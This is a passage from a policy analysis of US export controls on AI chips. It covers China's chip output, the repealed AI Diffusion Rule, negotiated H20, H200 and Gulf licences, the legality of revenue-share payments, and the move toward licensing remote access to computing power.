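SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes dies for Huawei's Ascend chips on a 7-nanometre process without EUV machines. Public estimates of output vary widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. The *Financial Times* had reported in February that Huawei planned to make 400,000, and Bloomberg reported in September that it was aiming for about 600,000 of the 910C alone in 2026. Kessler was describing capacity, while the press reports described plans, which Huawei could meet partly from its stock of TSMC dies.

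Yield, the share of dies that work, was improving. The *Financial Times* put it at close to 40 per cent for Huawei's AI chips in early 2025, double the figure a year before. Doubling the yield gives a plant twice as many working chips from the same machines, and export controls cannot stop it from learning by practice.

Memory has become the tighter limit. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei had stockpiled up to 13 million HBM stacks before the ban, enough for about 1.6 million 910C chips. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese manufacturer was yet producing HBM in volume in November 2026, although Huawei was shipping memory under its own name without saying who made it. *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in early December Huawei asked prospective buyers of its Ascend 960DT to supply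 their own HBM. Huawei's researchers plan to present a custom design in February 2027 with a connection twice as wide as that of HBM4, the latest standard, but a conference paper does not mean that mass production is near.

China has also made progress on lithography. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype EUV machine. It could generate EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

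### Faster self-sufficiency or lower output

Critics argue that the controls created a protected market for Chinese companies. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that the company's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95 per cent to 50 per cent, and later that it had fallen to zero. Cambricon, a Chinese AI chip designer, had revenue of 2.9 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, more than 40 times as much as a year earlier. Annual revenue at Naura, China's largest maker of chipmaking equipment, rose from 9.7 billion yuan in 2021 to 29.8 billion yuan in 2024. By June 2026 Huawei and Cambricon were set to dominate China's market for AI servers (Deng, 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*).

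Supporters look at total output instead of market share. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that Huawei would produce 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The share falls because Nvidia's output is growing faster than Huawei's. Supporters add that China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. It set up a national investment fund for the purpose in 2014.

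US controls can both hold down China's chip output and eventually strengthen its chip industry. Restrictions on Nvidia's chips increase demand for Chinese ones, while restrictions on equipment and memory limit how many Chinese companies can make. Strong demand and short supply should push prices up, and CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026) reports that Chinese manufacturers raised the prices of new AI chips by up to 50 per cent in 2026. But memory was becoming more expensive worldwide, so the controls explain only part of the increase. There is better evidence that the equipment and memory controls have held output down so far than that China will end up with a stronger industry, because nobody can observe what it would have built without them. BIS itself cited "substantial" evidence that China was responding to the controls by funding its own toolmakers.

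### Fabrication under a halt

China's chip output can be low enough to preserve an American lead but still too high for a halt. If all 200,000 chips in Kessler's estimate were 910Cs, they would equal about 160,000 H100s. That is nearly 80 times the cluster of 2,048 chips on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model, and China could add as much again every year. A system of compute licences would have to cover these chips, which would require either the Chinese government's cooperation or some way to stop Chinese factories from making them.

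Outside China, a few governments could control nearly all advanced production. ASML is in the Netherlands, several essential toolmakers are in Japan and the United States, and TSMC's most advanced factories are in Taiwan. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make almost all HBM. Each of these governments therefore has great influence over a halt and could undermine it by leaving. The United States secured Dutch and Japanese cooperation by negotiating and by threatening to extend its own law to their exports. It would have less leverage if it asked them to stop selling to American customers as well, because those customers buy far more AI chips than China does.

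Factories are also a good place to count chips. BIS already requires foundries to report the designer, model and quantity of the advanced chips they make for authorised designers. A licensing authority could use such reports to learn how many chips exist before they disperse among thousands of owners. But the requirement does not currently cover approved designers, so the reports leave out Nvidia.

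## The AI Diffusion Rule: a worldwide licence system that was never enforced

On 13 January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, BIS released its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence to send the strongest AI chips to any country. Earlier rules had restricted China and countries that might pass chips on to it. The new rule would also have limited how much computing power most other countries could import, and set conditions that approved data-centre companies had to keep meeting after the chips arrived. It is the most detailed scheme any government has written for licensing compute worldwide. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

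### Three groups of countries

The worldwide licence requirement covered chips in the upper tier, 3A090.a, and computers containing them. BIS would decide applications based on where the chips were going and where the buyer had its headquarters. The rule's text, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), gives the best treatment to the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan.

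A company with both its headquarters and its site in these favoured countries could receive any number of chips under a licence exception. It had to sign a certificate promising not to pass the chips to companies from other countries without BIS's permission, or rent them to such companies for training the most powerful models. Exporters had to send BIS the certificates of buyers receiving 253 million TPP or more (about 16,000 H100-equivalents).

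At the other extreme, BIS kept its presumption of denial for Country Group D:5 and Macau. All other countries fell in between, about 150 of them, according to Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership*. This middle group included India, Singapore, Israel, Saudi Arabia and 17 of the European Union's 27 members, among them Poland and Portugal.

### Country caps and small orders

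BIS gave each middle country a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. It would apply a presumption of approval to licence applications until the country reached its cap, and then refuse them. Chips that had arrived before 2025 did not count towards the cap. A government could have its country's cap raised by up to 100 per cent by giving assurances to Washington. *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a BIS web page, describes a public dashboard that BIS set up to show how much of each allocation it had licensed. Each application needed a purchase order, and licences would generally last one year instead of four. These rules would have made it harder for a buyer to reserve quota for chips it might never order.

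Dividing these limits by the H100's TPP of 15,832 converts them into H100-equivalents.

| Limit | Calculation | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 ÷ 15,832 | about 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 | about 49,900 |
| Country cap with full increase for government assurances | 1,580,000,000 ÷ 15,832 | about 99,800 |
| Company with national approval, in one country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 ÷ 15,832 | about 40,000 |
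| Company with national approval, in one country, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 ÷ 15,832 | about 319,900 |

CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* gives the same rounded figures for small orders and the basic country cap. The caps were set in computing power, so a country that bought newer chips would reach its cap with fewer chips. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so roughly 22,000 of them would have used up a country's allocation.

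Under the small-order exception, a buyer could receive chips totalling up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, and these chips did not count towards the country cap. The seller had to send BIS a certificate from the buyer and give advance notice of any shipment of 3.2 million TPP (about 200 H100s). BIS applied the limit to the buyer's ultimate parent company and to its purchases from all sellers, so a company could not get a larger allowance by setting up subsidiaries or using several suppliers.

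Unrelated buyers, however, each had their own allowance. Ten buyers using their full allowances for three years would together have received 51,000 H100s, slightly more than the country cap, without applying for a licence. A smuggler could have done the same with ten front companies by hiding their common ownership. The AI company Anthropic, which supported the rule, asked BIS in April 2025 to lower the small-order limit because of the risk of smuggling.

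### Approved data-centre companies

Companies that wanted more chips could apply for "validated end user" status. BIS already used this status to let trusted companies in China and India receive certain goods without a separate licence for each shipment. In October 2024, BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) extended the programme to data centres in other countries. A data centre would prove its security once, and American exporters could then ship to it under a general authorisation. BIS had not publicly named any approved data centre when the programme began, according to the law firm Nixon Peabody's *New Data Center Validated End User Authorization* (2024).

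The Diffusion Rule divided this authorisation into a universal and a national version. A company from a favoured country could apply for universal approval, which allowed it to build data centres anywhere outside D:5 and Macau. It could place no more than 25 per cent of its total AI computing power outside the favoured countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside that group. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American company with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore put up to 500,000 abroad, including up to 250,000 in middle countries, with at most 70,000 in any one of them.

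National approval covered a single country and was open to companies from anywhere except D:5 countries and Macau. An approved company's limit in that country rose each quarter, from about 40,000 H100-equivalents in early 2025 to about 320,000 in 2027. Chips for companies with either kind of approval did not count towards the country cap. A middle country could therefore host far more than 50,000 H100s if most belonged to owners who accepted BIS's conditions.

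BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* sets out those conditions. A data centre had to meet standards equivalent to FedRAMP High, the strictest level the US government sets for cloud services that hold its unclassified data, and have an outside assessor confirm this every year. Server areas could not have windows. The site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or a perimeter alarm with a 15-minute response time. The owner needed procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips, and could not depend on AI chips or advanced networking equipment from Chinese companies. The owner also had to deny unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, armed forces or intelligence services of a D:5 country.

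An applicant for national approval had to explain how it would verify that the chips stayed in the country. BIS suggested using "ping times", the time a machine takes to reply to a message from a secure server nearby. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick enough reply proves the machine is within a certain distance of the server.

Twice a year, approved companies had to report how many AI chips they had at each site and account for any they had lost, moved or resold. BIS could inspect their records on site. The drafting was untidy in places. For example, one provision required inventory reports on 15 January and 15 July, while another required a similar count on 1 February and 1 August.

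This approval resembled a compute licence even more closely than BIS's approved status for chip designers does. It limited a company's total installed computing power and imposed duties for as long as the company kept its status. An American company with universal approval would have had to report its chips inside the United States, because BIS needed the worldwide total to check the percentages. But an American company that did not want to build abroad had nothing to report. Buying more chips at home also increased the number that an approved company could install overseas. If BIS revoked a company's approval, it could cut off future supplies and seek penalties, but the conditions did not require the company to give up the chips it had.

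### Model weights

A company could evade limits on chips by training a model in a permitted country and sending it elsewhere. BIS therefore added an entry to the control list, 4E091, for the weights of the most powerful models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The entry covered unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If a training run achieves 40 per cent of that, which is typical, 50,000 H100s perform about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in just under two months. A buyer with 1,700 H100s would need almost five years. The small-order limit therefore initially kept any single buyer well below the threshold, but a country's full allocation, in one data centre, would have been enough to cross it several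 times a year. BIS addressed this partly by barring approved companies from training models above the threshold outside the favoured countries without permission. They could still fine-tune an existing model there, using up to 25 per cent of the compute of its original training, and run models for customers.

Sending controlled weights to any country required a licence, and BIS would presume denial if the recipient was headquartered outside the favoured countries. Companies from the favoured countries could store weights in a middle country under a licence exception if the site met the main security standards. BIS also extended the foreign direct product rule to weights by treating a data centre as a kind of factory. If a French company trained a model in France on controlled American chips, the weights counted as a product of those chips and fell under US law.

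The control exempted published models, so a developer could release its weights to everyone without a licence. It also exempted any closed model whose training took less compute than a developer would need to match the best published model, so the threshold rose as published models improved. This second exemption makes sense for a government trying to protect a lead, since there is little point in guarding weights that are no better than a free download. A halt plan could not exempt published models, because a developer could then escape the control by publishing a dangerous one.

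### Arguments over the rule

The Biden administration wanted other countries to use American AI technology, but on American conditions. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said it was essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails", but that the United States should avoid moving the technology itself offshore. The percentage limits addressed the offshoring concern by requiring each approved company to keep most of its capacity in favoured countries. The caps and reports would also have helped BIS see where large numbers of chips were going, and a buyer in a middle country would have needed either a licence or approval to build a large cluster. BIS said that its three-year schedule would give industry predictability while limiting the spread of the most advanced models and largest clusters.

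Brookings argued that the rule would create an artificial scarcity of chips in the middle countries and let a few American companies ration them. SemiAnalysis also expected the approved companies to be mainly large American cloud providers (*2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*). Nvidia called the rule misguided on the day of its release. Microsoft, which stood to gain from universal approval, wanted to keep the security standards but drop the caps. Its president, Brad Smith, warned in February 2025 that countries unable to rely on American supply would turn to China.

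Allies objected to the way the rule ranked them. Two European commissioners said they were concerned that it restricted some EU members and not others, although the EU is a single market. Harithas (2025), writing for CSIS, expected countries in the middle tier to seek promotion to the favoured tier or drift towards China, but also raised the possibility that they would form their own bloc.

The warning about Chinese suppliers was weaker in the short term than its supporters implied. Chinese factories could not meet demand at home in 2025, so they would have had few AI chips to export while the first caps applied. The risk would have grown if BIS had kept the caps tight after Chinese output increased. Offending allies was a more immediate problem, because a system that relies on foreign governments to help catch smugglers needs their goodwill.

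### Non-enforcement and repeal

CFR's *What to Know About the New U.S. AI Diffusion Policy* pointed out on the day of the rule's release that it depended on an incoming administration that had not written it. According to The National (2025), CSIS analysts thought in February that President Trump would probably keep the rule and might expand it. Instead, the Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it had told its officials not to enforce the rule. The department called the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive". It also said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by reducing them to "second-tier status", according to the risk-data company Kharon.

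The rule's text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months after the announcement. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether Commerce could suspend a rule this way without notifying Congress. Commerce argued that it had only begun repealing the rule and explained how it would use its discretion in the meantime. GAO disagreed in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). It concluded that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in force and that a blanket promise not to enforce it was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress before it could take effect.

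The confusion over older licence requirements arose because the Diffusion Rule had moved some of them to another part of the regulations. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that, even after BIS confirmed the headquarters test in May 2026, officials argued among themselves over whether the suspension had let Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries buy advanced chips without licences.

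A replacement took longer than expected. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Meanwhile, the administration negotiated chip sales to Gulf states one agreement at a time.

Officials had built some of the systems needed to run the rule before it was due to apply. Besides the dashboard, the government's export-filing system had new codes for shipments to companies with universal and national approval, which the notice *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* describes. But BIS never had to refuse an application because a country had reached its cap, or check an approved company's reported chip count against the chips on site. The rule shows that lawyers can write compute quotas, reporting duties and security standards into detailed regulations.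 It provides no evidence that these would have stopped diversion, or that BIS could have enforced them. The critics' prediction that the caps would drive countries to Chinese suppliers also went untested. The episode shows most clearly that a worldwide licensing system can be short-lived, since a new administration abandoned this one with a press release four months after its predecessor had published it.

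BIS formally repealed most of the rule on 19 November 2026, in the same document that imposed new controls on data centres renting computing power to Chinese companies. The deleted provisions include the worldwide licence requirement, the country caps, the small-order exception, the data-centre authorisations and the control on model weights, according to an investment newsletter (Gayed, 2026, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*).

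Two parts survived, according to Morrison Foerster. One is a licence exception for manufacturing, which lets private companies outside D:5 and Macau receive controlled chips to develop, assemble or store products for permitted customers. They must keep a count of the chips that enter and leave each site. The other is the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. Before 2025 the rule applied to foreign-made chips only if they were going to certain countries or companies, but it now applies to any destination. Most countries no longer face a general licence requirement for these chips, but BIS kept the jurisdiction it would need to impose one again.

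## Negotiated licences: the H20 and H200 for China, and chips for the Gulf

After dropping the Diffusion Rule and its published limits, the Trump administration decided the largest sales by negotiation. It used export licences to obtain a share of companies' revenue, investment in American data centres and, from China, rare-earth magnets.

### The H20 and the 15 per cent

On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, the chip it had designed to fall just below the 2023 limits. BIS imposed the requirement by letter, which it can do for a single company without amending the published thresholds. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory speed or the speed of its links to other chips. According to Nvidia's securities filing, officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took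 a charge of $4.5 billion for inventory and orders it could no longer use.

The government reversed course three months later. On 14 July Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant the licences. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said the sales were part of a trade deal under which China would resume exports of rare-earth magnets. He also played down the H20 as Nvidia's fourth-best chip, and said he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology.

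In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from licensed chip sales to China. President Trump told reporters that he had asked for 20 per cent and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang had negotiated it down. Fortune (2025) reports that Nvidia's finance chief told investors at the end of August that the government had still not published a regulation setting out the arrangement. It also reports that the company had received no H20 revenue from China that quarter, even though some customers had licences.

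By then the Chinese government was discouraging purchases. Its internet regulator had summoned Nvidia on 31 July to explain whether the H20 contained a "backdoor" that would let outsiders control it, which Nvidia denied. Officials also urged companies to buy Chinese chips. In the following quarter Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's earnings call. The US government's share of that would have been about $7.5 million.

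### The H200 rule

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China and that the government would take 25 per cent. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, and so the same TPP, which is nearly seven times the H20's. Its memory is larger and faster than the H100's.

The rule BIS published in January 2026 moved the H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. It set limits on TPP and memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read from and write to its memory. A chip must repeatedly read a model's weights from memory to produce an answer, so memory bandwidth often determines how fast it can run a large model. The figures below come from the manufacturers' specifications.

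| Chip | TPP (limit: below 21,000) | Memory bandwidth (limit: below 6,500 GB/s) | Review for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell generation) | about 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

In 2026 BIS fitted the TPP limit to products already on sale, setting it less than 1 per cent above the TPP of AMD's chip. In 2022, by contrast, Nvidia had designed a product to fit the limit.

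BIS also set a condition for sales to Chinese buyers that rent out computing power. The exporter must verify that neither the buyer nor its customers will pass model weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees. This revives a small part of the Diffusion Rule's control on weights, but it relies on a promise by the customer that an American exporter can do little to check after the sale.

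The cap on volume, at half of shipments to American customers, is also looser than it appears, because BIS counts those shipments from the day the product first went on sale. The allowance therefore grows with every American order and has no absolute ceiling.

### How the government collects 25 per cent

The BIS rule does not mention the 25 per cent payment, which the government collects as an import tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the chips must enter the United States before going to China, because case-by-case review covers only exports from the United States and the laboratory tests must take place there.

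When they do, they incur a tariff that Trump imposed in January 2026 under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets the President restrict imports that threaten national security. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the tariff used the same performance thresholds as the export rule. The tariff exempted chips for American data centres and several other domestic uses. Importers can normally reclaim the duty on goods they re-export, but Trump's proclamation ruled out refunds.

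### Approved and delivered

The government approved far more chips than Nvidia delivered. ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) gives figures that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on 19 November. By 11 May 2026 BIS had approved 879,868 H200s and MI325Xs for Chinese companies and their foreign subsidiaries, about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million requested in 21 applications. The approved chips would still have supplied at least 880,000 H100-equivalents, more than five times the roughly 160,000 that the BIS chief estimated Huawei could have made in 2025.

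The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Defense Department has identified all four as having ties to the Chinese military. Exporters had to certify that the chips were not for a "military end user", but a company can have such ties without falling into that separate legal category.

Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by 24 February, a Commerce official told Congress (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026)). In July, BIS's Jeffrey Kessler still described exports as "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August, Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had since received about 10,000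 each. Those 20,000 chips were about 2 per cent of the number approved. The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026) puts the first shipments at less than 1 per cent of $89 billion in quarterly data-centre revenue, so a 25 per cent charge would have raised at most about $220 million.

A company needed permission from both the American and Chinese governments to install an H200 in mainland China, and the Chinese government was the main obstacle. Within days of Trump's announcement, David Sacks, then his AI adviser, said that China was "rejecting" the chip (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). By August, China was admitting H200s under its own case-by-case import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of the chips that the US allowed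 each company to buy had to stay outside the mainland. In practice that meant Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run so many chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China in November, although it still had approvals. Huang had just resigned over a relationship with a former executive of a Singapore cloud company under investigation for diverting chips, and Congress was moving to restrict sales. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that older chips needed no further restrictions. The January rule remained in force, so Nvidia could apply for more licences.

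### Chips for the Gulf

The administration offered the Gulf states newer chips in exchange for investment. During Trump's visit in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies building data centres there. In return, the Emirates committed to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates.

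If the chips were B200s, G42's share alone would be about 230,000 H100-equivalents a year. The Diffusion Rule would have capped the whole country at about 50,000 over three years, although an approved company could have installed up to 320,000 there by 2027.

Actual licences came later and for smaller amounts:

| Recipient | Date | Quantity licensed |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, in the Emirates | September 2025 | Equivalent of 60,400 A100s |
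| G42, in the Emirates | November 2025 | Up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s or equivalent |
| Humain, in Saudi Arabia | November 2025 | Up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s or equivalent |

The GB300 is a later Blackwell product, and 35,000 of its processors equal at least 80,000 H100s. Commerce announced the G42 and Humain licences a day after the Saudi crown prince visited the White House and promised to raise his country's planned investment in the United States from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion.

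Commerce said both companies would have to meet rigorous security and reporting requirements, but its announcement did not list them. Microsoft said its licences carried cybersecurity and national security conditions. Before Microsoft bought a stake in it in 2024, G42 had agreed to remove Huawei equipment and sell its Chinese investments. Outsiders cannot tell whether these safeguards are as strict as those in the Diffusion Rule, because the terms of individual licences are confidential.

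Negotiating in private also invites suspicion about motives. The *New York Times* reported in September 2025 that, two weeks before the chip agreement, an Emirati investment firm with the same chairman as G42 had agreed to use $2 billion of a digital currency issued by a Trump family business. The newspaper found no evidence that one was explicitly offered in exchange for the other, and the White House denied any conflict of interest. A published quota would have set the number of chips without a private negotiation.

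### Is it legal to charge for a licence?

The US Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Supreme Court has applied this strictly, striking down a tax on insurance for exported goods in *United States v. IBM* (1996). It also struck down a harbour charge on exports in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998) because the government set the charge as a percentage of the cargo's value. The government may charge exporters for a service, but the amount must roughly match their use of it. A 15 per cent share of revenue is unrelated to the cost of reviewing a licence application.

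The Export Control Reform Act also forbids the government to charge any fee in connection with submitting, processing or considering an export licence application. Congress could repeal this ban, but it cannot authorise a tax that the Constitution forbids.

In August 2025 the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, told reporters that the Commerce Department was still working out the legality and mechanics of the 15 per cent arrangement. If Nvidia and AMD could not get licences without agreeing to pay, it is unconvincing to defend the payment as a voluntary contract rather than a tax. The same defence would let the government avoid the constitutional ban on export taxes by getting every exporter to agree to pay.

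The 25 per cent tariff was a better answer, because the Constitution permits duties on imports and a customs duty is not a licence fee. JD Supra calls the payment a fee and Lawfare calls it a tariff, and the legal case may depend on which is right. The government can rely on *Cornell v. Coyne* (1904), in which the Supreme Court upheld a manufacturing tax on cheese made for export. But that tax fell equally on cheese sold at home. The chip tariff exempts most American uses and denies refunds to exporters, so a challenger could argue that it is an export tax collected a few days before export. The challenger could also question the tariff's legal basis, national security, by asking what threat a chip poses when it stops briefly in an American laboratory on its way to China.

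A court may never rule on whether the payment condition is lawful. Nvidia and AMD are the obvious companies to bring a case because they pay the money, but they also need the government's goodwill for their next licences. When only the licence holders are well placed to challenge a condition, it can last a long time even if it is unlawful.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Congress responded with a bill modelled on its oversight of arms sales. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on 19 December 2025. His draft required the administration to notify Congress before licensing any chip at least as capable as the H20 for sale to adversaries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). The committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January. Jim Banks, a Republican, and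 Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, introduced a Senate version on 30 April, which the advocacy group FDD Action (2026) endorsed.

The sponsors then attached the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July it entered the Senate version, where negotiators cut a proposed two-year ban on selling Blackwell-class chips to 18 months, according to a news report reposted on the *Tech* page of Senator Jim Banks' office (2026). Support grew after Huang's resignation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a growing consensus for limits (Reuters, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the sponsors needed to include the measure in the final defence package (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*,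 2026). Congress had not voted on the package by 4 December.

The latest version, as Faisal describes it, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. H200 sales could therefore continue unless Congress blocked them, which is hard to do. Under the arms-sales law, Congress must pass a joint resolution, which the President can veto, and it has never stopped a sale this way. The 30-day review would mainly force the administration to disclose and defend each licence. The ban would constrain the administration more, because officials could not waive it in exchange for magnets or investment.

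### Dependence on American chips, or a weaker licence

Supporters of the sales argue that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Developers who write software for Nvidia's chips find it harder to switch to Huawei's, and every Nvidia sale takes revenue from a Chinese competitor. Kessler said in the Bureau of Industry and Security press release announcing the January rule that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

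Chinese companies wanted the chips and requested 3.4 million of them. But the argument assumes that the Chinese government would let these companies become dependent, and the government mostly refused. It restricted the H20 within weeks of the American reversal and admitted the H200 only in small numbers, while Huawei and Cambricon took over its market. The policy has therefore produced little evidence of dependence, although too few chips have reached Chinese buyers for a fair test. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) also argued, in a letter to Lutnick, that controls on equipment and memory had kept Chinese companies from making advanced AI chips at scale, and that the shortage was severe enough for the government to ration SMIC's capacity. If so, large H200 sales would have relieved a shortage that American policy had created.

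The other reading is that a licence with wide discretion loosens under commercial or diplomatic pressure. The H20 is the clearest example. In April 2025 officials said the chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and in July they allowed its sale in exchange for magnets without explaining why that risk had fallen. The H200 is a more mixed case, because BIS kept Blackwell chips out, required independent testing and refused most of the quantity requested. Defenders of the H200 decision can also point out that an older chip threatens the American lead less once American companies have moved on to a better one.

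That defence would not work for a licence meant to prevent the development of dangerous AI. The H200 did not become less powerful when Nvidia released Blackwell, and better algorithms let developers do more with it each year. A safety limit would need to stay fixed or tighten as technology improved, but the export limit for case-by-case sales to China rose from a TPP of 4,800 to 21,000. Even the small deliveries of 2026 matter by this standard, since 20,000 H200s are nearly ten times as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3.

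A government that wanted to keep its safety licences from being bargained away would have to remove some of the discretion that made these deals possible. It could write the limits into a statute, as Congress proposes to do for Blackwell chips, and publish the terms of each licence. It could also bar the licensing agency from accepting payment, because a government that collects 25 per cent of each sale loses money when it refuses a licence. The statute could let the agency tighten limits without legislative approval, so that it could act as quickly as BIS did on the A800, but require a vote of the legislature to relax them. Legislators bargain too, however, and the Senate had shortened its Blackwell ban by six months before it took effect.

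## The November 2026 rule: licences for data centres that rent out computing power

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could use advanced chips that it could not lawfully buy. It could rent them from a data centre in Malaysia or Japan and send its work there over the internet. The chips never entered China, and the company that received them was not Chinese, so neither the destination test nor the headquarters test applied.

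The gap came from a BIS advisory opinion of January 2009, reaffirmed in 2014, that placed cloud computing outside the EAR, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The EAR control goods, software and technology, and someone who rents a remote machine receives none of these. But a developer who trains a model on rented chips can download the finished weights, and so gets most of what an owner would.

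### Attempts to close the gap

In October 2023 President Biden ordered American cloud companies to report on foreign use of their services, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. In 2024 the House passed a bill by Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, to change the statute, but it died in the Senate without a vote (Caixin Global, *US House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips*, 2026). On 12 January 2026 the House passed Lawler's new bill, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026), it would let BIS license remote access and punish violations, as it does for exports.

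According to the summary on CongressDocket, a bill-tracking site, the bill's definition of remote access covers any foreign person who uses a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than the item's location. That would include a Chinese company using chips in Virginia as well as in Malaysia. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* notes that the government would first have to find that the use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, and the Senate had not passed it when BIS issued its own rule ten months later.

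BIS had meanwhile been applying its existing powers more broadly. On the day it dropped the Diffusion Rule, it warned in *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) that giving Chinese companies access to chips for training AI could assist weapons programmes or military intelligence. A supplier might therefore need a licence to sell chips to a cloud company, but only if it knew both that the cloud company would train models for a restricted party and that the models would serve one of those purposes, as Wiley explained in *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*. Few suppliers would know what the models were for. BIS also told exporters to check data centres of 10 megawatts or more more carefully, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance*. A 10-megawatt site can power roughly 7,000 H100s.

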